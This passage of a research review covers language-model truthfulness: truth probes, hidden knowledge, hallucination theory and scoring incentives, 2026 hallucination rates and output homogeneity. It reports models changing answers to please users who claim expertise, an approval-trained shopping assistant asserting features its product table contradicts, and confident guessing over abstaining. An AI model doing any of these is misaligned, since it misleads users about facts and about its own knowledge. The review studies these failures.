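In their experiment, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a given subject in the training data. If real models acquire the signal the same way, they will represent a myth as true when it dominates the training text.

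### Where the probes fail

The transfer that Marks and Tegmark found has limits, even on very simple sentences. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B. It was nearly perfect on other plain statements from the fourth layer onward, but between layers 4 and 10 it scored close to 0 on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In those layers, the probe seems to have picked up whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of negation. In the middle layers, it handled both kinds of statement.

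Problems were more persistent with statements that require several steps. One set required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Likewise, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The truth direction also depended on the wording around a statement. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the direction they found was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question.

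They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and looked only for linear signals, so a larger model or a more flexible probe might do better. They also note that the harder statements are longer, which could account for some of the decline. Still, a claim in a literature review, such as "two of these five trials found a benefit", is more like the counting task than like "Paris is in France". These results give no reason to expect that a probe trained on simple facts would work on such a claim.

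Most probes also assume that a model represents every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that these labels come from people. A map shows that "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for either label.

One study tested 16 open models, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, on true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. It also included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned about. Three standard probes, built to classify statements as true or false, were allowed to give no answer when the evidence did not single out one label. They still often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence.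 The probes also transferred poorly from one subject to another, and in some settings they did worse than asking the model directly.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then built a probe that examines every token in a statement and has separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither". It transferred better than the other probes. Its directions for true and false were close to independent rather than opposite, with an effective rank of 1.93 on a scale where 1 means they lie on a single line and 2 means they are fully independent. Pushing activations along the "true" direction had an effect specific to correct answers of 0.439 standard deviations, compared with 0.155 for the type of probe that Marks and Tegmark had recommended.

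The separate signal for "neither" may be the most useful of these results, because a model needs something like it to abstain when it lacks an answer. But "Staakess" and "Marbate" are odd strings of letters as well as unknown places, and the probe may be responding partly to the spelling. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that using invented names to represent what a model doesn't know needs further validation. A better test would use real facts from after the model's training ended.

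In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the successes with the failures. Working mainly with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they found that probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The same probes did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) at detecting answers the model had changed to match a user's stated view. But a single probe trained on all the data sets did well on each. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a general truth signal, because a probe trained on one subject may pick up a signal specific to that subject. The researchers conclude that models contain both general and subject-specific truth signals.

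However, the model may make little use of the general signal. In a smaller Llama model, pushing the activations along most of the subject-specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, but pushing them along the general direction slightly weakened it.

The switched answers that Ying and colleagues call lies may not be lies. In their scenarios, the user claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and prefers a different answer from the model's first. Deferring to an expert can be reasonable. If the model's internal estimate changed along with its answer, there was no lie for a probe to detect.

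### Missing information and unreported information

A model can give a false answer because it lacks the information, or because it has the information but outputs something else. Adam Kalai's birthday is an example of missing information. If the date was never in the training text, no probe can extract it from the activations.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that models sometimes encode an answer they do not give. They applied probes to answers the models wrote, rather than to statements supplied by an experimenter. Correctness was easiest to detect at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions put to a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a probe at those tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for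 a probe at the last token and 0.75 for the best method they tested that used only the model's output probabilities. In some cases, a probe identified the correct answer from the activations even though the model usually got the question wrong.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how large this gap is. They score a model's knowledge of a fact by taking every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer:

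K = (pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher) / (all pairs)

If there are one correct and four incorrect candidates, and the correct one ranks above three of the others, K is 0.75. They computed K from two kinds of outward measure, the probability that the model produces each answer and the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is right. They also computed K from a probe on the model's activations. They call knowledge hidden if the probe ranks answers better than every outward measure.

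The test used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Across three small open models, the probe's score exceeded the best outward score by an average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

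These figures measure recognition of correct answers rather than the ability to produce them. For that 9% of questions, the researchers had to add the correct answer to the list before the probe could pick it out, so a user would never have seen that answer. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among answers the model had produced itself, accuracy rose by a smaller 12% in relative terms. The gap need not come from incentives to mislead, since a model can fail to retrieve a name it would rank first if the name were on the list.

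In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the product table was in the prompt, so retrieval was not the difficulty. Their Bullshit Index, which rose after approval training, compares the model's claims with its own beliefs. A model that faithfully reports a mistaken belief gets a low score, so the index separates the gap between belief and statement from ordinary error. Llama-2-7b, the older of their two models, changed in much the same way as Llama-3-8b, whose results were given earlier. The share of its answers claiming that a feature was present rose from 18.8% to 70.9% when the table showed that the feature was absent, and from 22.3% to 79.1% when the table left the matter open. In the open cases, the model failed to report that it lacked the information.

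Liang and colleagues measured "belief" by the probabilities of the model's multiple-choice answers, not with a probe. Gekhman and colleagues would count this as an outward measure. The index therefore shows that a model's answers in one format no longer agree with its answers in another, but it doesn't show what the activations contained.

Ying and colleagues compared pretrained Llama models with their post-trained versions. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 at detecting the switched answers in both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter pretrained models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the post-trained versions. A probe trained on the switched answers themselves still detected them almost perfectly in the post-trained 70-billion model. Post-training seems to have changed how the model represents these cases without erasing the difference between them.

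### What remains of the charge of indifference

Learning to predict text can give a model internal states that differ between simple true and false statements, and the model's output changes when experimenters alter those states. For such statements, the model's answer therefore depends on something that correlates with truth. These probe results weaken the argument by Hicks and colleagues that a system designed to produce likely text is indifferent to truth.

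Someone who thinks models only predict plausible text could reply that the experiments have found just a record of what people usually write. The experiments do not rule this out, and Ravfogel and colleagues' account predicts it. The difference between such a record and the truth hardly matters for the location of Paris, but it matters a great deal for a research question on which the common view is wrong.

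The charge fits best when a model has the relevant information but its claims stop depending on it, as happened with the shopping assistant. It would be misleading to apply it to a birthday the model doesn't know, because the model then has no information to disregard.

For now, probes give little direct help to a researcher who wants to know which kind of error an assistant has made. They require access to the model's activations, which providers of closed commercial models do not give to users. Even with access, a probe trained on simple facts could fail on the multi-step claims that are hardest to check by hand.

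## Hallucination: why models state plausible falsehoods

Most research on hallucination examines why models that lack a fact so often state something plausible instead of answering "I don't know", and whether developers can train them not to.

### Three errors with one name

People use the word "hallucination" for at least three errors, and a researcher has to check for each in a different way.

One kind of hallucination is a false claim about the world, which readers can catch only with evidence from outside the conversation. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match. None suggested the Production Guild of Great Britain, and none replied that it didn't know.

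A model can also make a claim that its source does not support. Suppose an article reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 adults, and a model summarizes it as showing that the drug prevents strokes. The summary misreports the article even if the drug does prevent strokes. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken article will be false. To find unsupported claims, the researcher has to compare the summary with the article.

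An invented reference lists authors, a title and a journal for an article that does not exist. The claim it is meant to support may still be true. A library catalogue will show whether the article exists, but a model can also cite a real article for something it does not contain, and readers have to read the article to find that out.

Definitions differ on these points. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts a response as a hallucination if it departs from the user's input or from the training data. This excludes a myth that a model repeats from its training data, which would count as a hallucination under the definition given earlier and used by Kalai and colleagues. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate headings for factual hallucinations and input hallucinations. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which errors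 the testers counted.

### Writing answers and judging them

Kalai and colleagues give the most developed explanation of false claims about the world in an article published in *Nature* in May 2026. (Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.) They compare producing a correct answer with the seemingly easier task of judging whether a given answer is correct. They show that a pretrained model's probabilities can be used to judge answers, and that if this method often misjudges them, the model must also produce errors.

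The analysis divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood. The analysis assumes that training text follows a distribution p that never produces an error. The pretrained model is another distribution, p̂, fitted to samples from p.

To turn the model into a judge, they imagine a test in which half the items come from p, and so are valid, while the other half are errors picked at random. For each item, the question is "Is this response valid?" The judge answers yes if the model gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise no. Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

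err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the generative error rate, the probability that a text the model produces is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the misclassification rate, the share of items in the is-it-valid test that the judge gets wrong.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- **δ** measures miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the difference, ignoring sign, between the total probability of T under the model and under the training distribution.

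When the last two terms are small, the model produces errors at least about twice as often as its probabilities misjudge validity.

For example, a question about one person's birthday has 1 correct answer and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is wrong only about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so T is empty and δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

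The factor of two arises because half of the test's texts are valid and half are errors. If the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, while its weight in the test is only 1/(2|E|). The error therefore adds at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the judge rejects valid texts, it does so because the model gives them low probabilities. A calibrated model gives the low-probability texts the same total probability as the training distribution does. The valid texts among them can account for only a little of this total, because there are few of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the total must therefore fall on errors.

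This result is useful because statisticians already know a good deal about why classifiers fail. Sometimes the model is the wrong type for the task. The language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the two prompts are equally common, the model gets at least half of its completions wrong. Current models do not have this two-word limit, but their difficulty with counting letters is a similar mismatch.

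Other failures occur because there is no pattern to learn, as with people's birthdays. Pretrained models seldom misspell words, by contrast, because spelling follows rules they can learn from examples.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern. They assume that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. They also assume that the training text contains only correct answers and "I don't know" responses. A question is a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N.

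The singleton rate matters because it estimates the share of questions about facts the model has never seen, even though the model may well have memorized the facts it saw once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the collection. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 999 don't include that person's birthday. So the next statement from the same source also has about a 20% chance of concerning someone new.

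The next step of the proof by Kalai and colleagues deals with those unseen facts. Since the training text contains no information about them, nothing changes if we imagine that the correct answers are drawn only after training has finished. By then the judge has already settled which dates it will accept. Whatever it accepts, its expected misclassification rate on these questions is one half, the same as a coin toss. Doubling one half gives one, so Theorem 1 turns the share of unseen facts into a minimum error rate. With probability of at least 99%,

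err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This approximation is good only for large collections of birthday statements. With a billion statements and perfect calibration, the formula gives a minimum rate of 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.005, or about 19%. With a million, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls below 8%.

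By contrast, nearly all country capitals appear many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the formula sets no minimum. The same goes for Einstein's birthday, but not for a birthday that appears only in a local obituary.

A calibrated model can come close to this minimum error rate. The supplement to the article describes a procedure that memorizes every fact in the training text and picks a random date for everyone else. Its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate. It also answers "I don't know" to each question exactly as often as that reply occurs in the training distribution, which helps to explain why adding such replies to the training text would not cure hallucination. A model can learn from these replies how often people don't know someone's birthday, which is different from learning which birthdays are missing from its own training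 text.

References fit this account less well. Few of them should appear only once in the training data, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the kind of model used, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text would. This is plausible, but their theorems do not show it.

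### What the theorems assume

The results apply to a pretrained model before any later training. They also require δ to be small, and the pretraining loss pushes δ toward zero, as it does other kinds of miscalibration. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since δ compares the model with the training text at only one threshold. Even a model that knows no language and gives every text the same probability meets this requirement.

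The theorems assume error-free training text, so mistakes in real text should only add to a model's errors. They also assume that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text answers them. A researcher who asks mostly about obscure trials or minor historical figures could see a higher error rate than the singleton rate suggests.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of the result on facts seen once, which did not include prompts or the option of abstaining. Miao and Kearns later tested the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration, and their results largely support it, according to Kalai and colleagues. This does not explain why current assistants still hallucinate, even though developers train them further after pretraining and have many techniques for reducing errors.

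### Why guessing survives later training

Most benchmarks give a model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On the birthday question, a random guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds generally: whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, some guess has a higher expected score than any abstention. Over 365 such questions, a model that always guessed would gain about one point and make about 364 errors, yet it would rank above a model that always abstained.

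Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, so a technique that reduces errors by making a model abstain more can appear to make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four leaderboards to see how common this scoring is. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. WildBench uses a language model to grade responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some issues, such as hallucinations. A response of "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

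Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, reports calibration alongside accuracy. Calibration is a poor substitute for counting hallucinations, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence in each answer would be perfectly calibrated.

The article also revisits the SimpleQA comparison, in which o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini on accuracy but made far more errors. GPT-5-mini had declined to answer most questions, but it nearly stopped abstaining when the prompt told both models to make their best guess and that errors carried no penalty. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, while its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

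In a plain-language account of the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few separate tests for hallucination won't remove the incentive to guess, because developers will still care more about the main scoreboards. This incentive exists, but neither version of the paper measures how much of the hallucination in current assistants it causes. Developers can also train models to abstain despite the scoreboards, and the large differences between recent models suggest that some have.

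### Stating the price of an error

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs L points. A model with a probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L points from answering. That is more than zero when q is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

so t is the confidence above which the model should answer. The table shows the thresholds for four penalties, along with the expected score for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

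| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | Abstain |

A benchmark can achieve the same thing by rewarding abstention. If an error earns 0 and abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

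No single penalty for errors suits every use, because a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for an elevator could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" evaluations, in which each question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A good model would then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain more as the penalty rises. They want developers to add these rules to the main benchmarks instead of creating new specialized ones.

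*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) proposes a different change to scoring, which accounts for how a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. All six models tested had negative scores on half of the 12 existing benchmarks adapted to this method.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make a technique for reducing hallucinations look worthwhile. They put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The technique was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and "I don't know" otherwise.

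Each cell below shows the average score without the check, then with it. In the first two columns of scores, the prompt did not mention scoring.

| Model | Penalty 0, unstated | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
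| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

With a penalty of 0, the score is accuracy. When the scoring was unstated, the check lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check. But it also reduced the share of questions that each model got wrong, which is the first column of scores minus the second. That share fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5.

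When the scoring was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, where abstaining is pointless, the researchers changed the technique so that the model used the same extra computation to pick the better of its two answers. That improvement does not show that a model can abstain without losing points under ordinary accuracy scoring.

Stating the penalty in the prompt also helped when no check was used. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Researchers can easily add such an instruction to their own prompts, although this experiment tested it only on short factual questions.

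At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than three right answers for each wrong one, so fewer than 75% of a model's answers were correct, although its instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were correct. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

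### Is hallucination inevitable?

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper, makes its claim only about calibrated models. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, and the theorems allow for this. Suppose the training text answers 90% of birthday questions and says "I don't know" to the rest. The judge built from the always-abstaining model rejects every correct date. Correct dates make up 45% of the test, so twice the judge's misclassification rate is 0.9. But the model abstains 100% of the time and the text only 10%, so δ is also 0.9. The two terms cancel, and the theorem permits an error rate of zero.

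Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-trained assistant should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense. It should abstain more often than the people who wrote its training text, and on different questions. They conclude that hallucination results from training objectives and scoring, and is not an inherent defect of language models.

This is a sound reply to the claim that hallucination is logically inevitable. It is less reassuring in practice, because a useful assistant has to abstain on the right questions, and for that it needs some sign of which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Disagreement between two answers is one such sign, and the probes described in the previous section found others in models' activations, but none of them catches every error. The consistency check missed errors when the model judged its two answers to agree, and for Claude Opus 4.5 these still amounted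 to a fifth of all the questions. The check also discarded between 3 and 13 correct answers for every 100 questions.

A model that has learned a widespread mistake may give the same wrong answer every time, with high confidence. Penalizing guesses would not make it abstain, because it assigns that answer a high probability. The theorems exclude this case because they assume the training text has no errors.

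Abstention is also harder to apply to longer texts. The answer to a short question is right, wrong or withheld, and Kalai and colleagues say they kept to these three options for simplicity. A literature summary might contain 100 separate claims. If each had a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one falsehood would be 63%. The model would have to omit or qualify the doubtful claims rather than refuse to write the summary, and most current scoring doesn't measure whether it does this.

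### Hallucination rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the closed-book test mentioned earlier, shows how much models have improved and how much a hallucination rate depends on its denominator. It has 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources in six domains, including health, law and software engineering. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

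When Artificial Analysis released its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025, only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026 the company replaced the test with a version that drops questions too easy to distinguish between models, which lowered most scores. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and 79% accuracy. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 43 with 67% accuracy on the older version.

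The difference between accuracy and score is the share of all questions that a model got wrong, which is about 12% for Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis instead calculates its "hallucination rate" by dividing the wrong answers by all the questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined. For Fable 5.2 that is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. The table gives both figures and the share of wrong answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. It also includes Claude Mythos Preview's results on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult factual questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card, gives these results as 60.1% correct and 12.9% unsure.

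| Model and test | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 12% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1 | 24% | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 100Q-Hard | 27% | 31% | 68% |

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate could accurately be reported as 12% or 57%, depending on the measure. The middle column is the most relevant for someone deciding whether to believe an answer the model has given. The last column shows how the model behaves when it doesn't have the right answer. In those cases, Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer more often than not.

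Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4% of the questions they did not answer correctly, so they were wrong on at most about 4% of all questions. Their accuracy must also be much lower than Fable 5.2's, because with so few errors, an accuracy above about 66% would have put them among the top three scores, and Fable 5.2 holds all three at different settings. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm an error does. If each of Fable 5.2's errors lost it 9 points instead of 1, its score would fall from 67 to about −29, although a model told about the higher penalty might abstain more.

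A model that knows little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines nearly every question it would get wrong, even when that is most of them. On the older version, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

These rates come from questions chosen to be difficult, which models had to answer from memory, so they do not measure how often an ordinary sentence from an assistant is false. Seeing the questions in advance probably did not affect the rates, because Artificial Analysis found almost the same scores across 86 models on its published questions as on its private ones.

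OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a sample of ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. It measures the share of responses that contain any error and the share that repeat the reported error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the rates are much higher than in normal use because it chose conversations that were prone to hallucination. This choice may also favor Astra, because the sample leaves out questions that older models got right and Astra might get wrong.

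The same system card describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. A response fails if its final message does not acknowledge the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This failure is especially awkward for researchers because an answer produced from memory can look the same as one based on documents the model has just read.

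## Consensus-averaging: the pull toward the common view

Experts disagree about many research questions, so a model's training text often contains several answers to the same question. Consensus-averaging is the pull of a model's answers toward the most common view in that text or among the model's raters. This pull is real, but some results from 2026 contradict the stronger claim that models can only restate the consensus. People who think of language models as text predictors sometimes draw that conclusion.

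### Reproducing, sharpening and blending

Suppose that, of the articles about a drug in a model's training text, 60% recommend a dose of 10 mg, 30% recommend 20 mg and 10% recommend 60 mg. Someone who complains that the model "averages" its sources could mean that it gives each dose in the same proportion as the articles, that it gives the majority dose nearly every time, or that it blends the doses into one that nobody recommends. The table shows how often the model would give each answer in each case if a user asked many times.

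| What the model does | 10 mg | 20 mg | 60 mg | 18 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the spread | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Sharpens it (shares squared) | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Sharpens it more (shares to the fourth power) | 94% | 6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Blends the views into their mean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

(In the sharpened rows, the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%.)

A researcher who asks only once can't tell the first three rows apart. Even a model that reproduces the spread perfectly will probably answer 10 mg, without mentioning that 40% of the articles disagree. A researcher who asked repeatedly would soon see all three doses in the first row, but in the third row, 20 mg would appear about once in 17 attempts and 60 mg only about once in a thousand. The researcher needs a single answer that describes all three views and the evidence for each.

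Sharpening helps when the most common answer is true and hurts when it is false. In the earlier example about Australia, 95% of passages named Canberra and 5% named Sydney. Squaring those shares raises Canberra to 99.7%, which nearly eliminates the error. But if 60% of passages repeat a myth and 30% give the truth, raising the shares to the fourth power reduces the truth's share to 6%.

The studies discussed below measure sharpening, and the evidence for blending is much weaker. In prose, a blend might be a statement that a treatment has "a modest benefit" when some trials found a large benefit and others found none. Sharpening alone would not produce this, because it favors answers that were already common. Something else would have to favor the compromise, such as raters who like moderate-sounding answers.

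### Where the pull comes from

One cause is how often a finding appears in the training text. Each passage that repeats a finding adds to the pretraining loss, whether or not it adds evidence, so a trial that fifty articles cite affects the model far more than an equally good trial that two articles cite. Repetition in post-training text has the same effect on a smaller scale. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Hamilton and Mimno on one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and men called Elias. They traced it to 3,053 stories in the model's post-training data.

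Raters' tastes are another cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text and that preference training passes this preference on to the model. They tested the idea on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a data set in which raters scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness score to the response that was more probable under a pretrained model.

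Zhang and colleagues represent this by splitting the reward for a response y into two parts (leaving out a noise term):

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π(y)

Here r_true is how useful the response really is, π(y) is the probability that the pretrained model gives it, and α is the weight that raters put on familiarity. They estimated α at 0.57 using one pretrained model and 0.65 using another. Preference training maximizes this reward minus a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training gives each response a probability proportional to

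π(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several responses are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so training raises the original probabilities to the power γ. When α equals β, γ is 2, which gives the squared shares in the table. When α is three times β, γ is 4.

The formula shows that if the penalty is weak, raters' mild preference for familiar text can shift a model's output strongly toward it. It is less certain that this preference is a bias. Clear writing is probably more predictable than muddled writing, so raters who rewarded clarity would also produce a positive α.

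Finally, the software that picks each token can narrow the distribution further. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors likely tokens. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and a temperature of 0 always selects the most likely token. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens. At 0.9, it keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches 90%. If a single token decided between the three doses, 10 mg and 20 mg would together reach 90%, and the model would never recommend 60 mg.

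### How alike the answers are

The best-known measurements come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 responses from each model tested to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as for a motto or a product description. The main results cover 25 models. The paper measured the similarity of two responses by converting each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists, with 1 meaning identical. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' responses to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a page about success and wealth.

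In one example, they asked for a metaphor about time. Plotted in two dimensions, the responses formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute much of this. They point out that unrelated requests are a weak baseline, since any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They therefore measured the similarity between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

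They also found that the two-cluster description was wrong. In responses from 43 of the original models, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving, while the rest were spread over many rare metaphors. Sharpening would produce this pattern. But nobody measured what people would write, and the river has been a standard metaphor for time since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit instead of exaggerating it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

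Comparing a model with its own earlier versions avoids the need for a human baseline. Zhang and colleagues did this with Tulu, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They asked each version to continue poems and scored the diversity of the results as one minus their average similarity. The score was 45.4% for the pretrained model, 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. Most of the loss occurred before preference training, so raters' taste for the familiar can't be the whole explanation. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites other work that also identifies instruction tuning as a major source of the loss. But *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* summarizes a study by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. The stage responsible may differ between models and tasks.

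Verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five responses with their probabilities instead of a single response, can recover much of the lost variety. It kept the diversity of Tulu's poems at around 30% after preference training. When Zhang and colleagues used ordinary prompts to ask models to name a US state, the models kept returning states such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead listed states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state's name appears in a large pretraining corpus.

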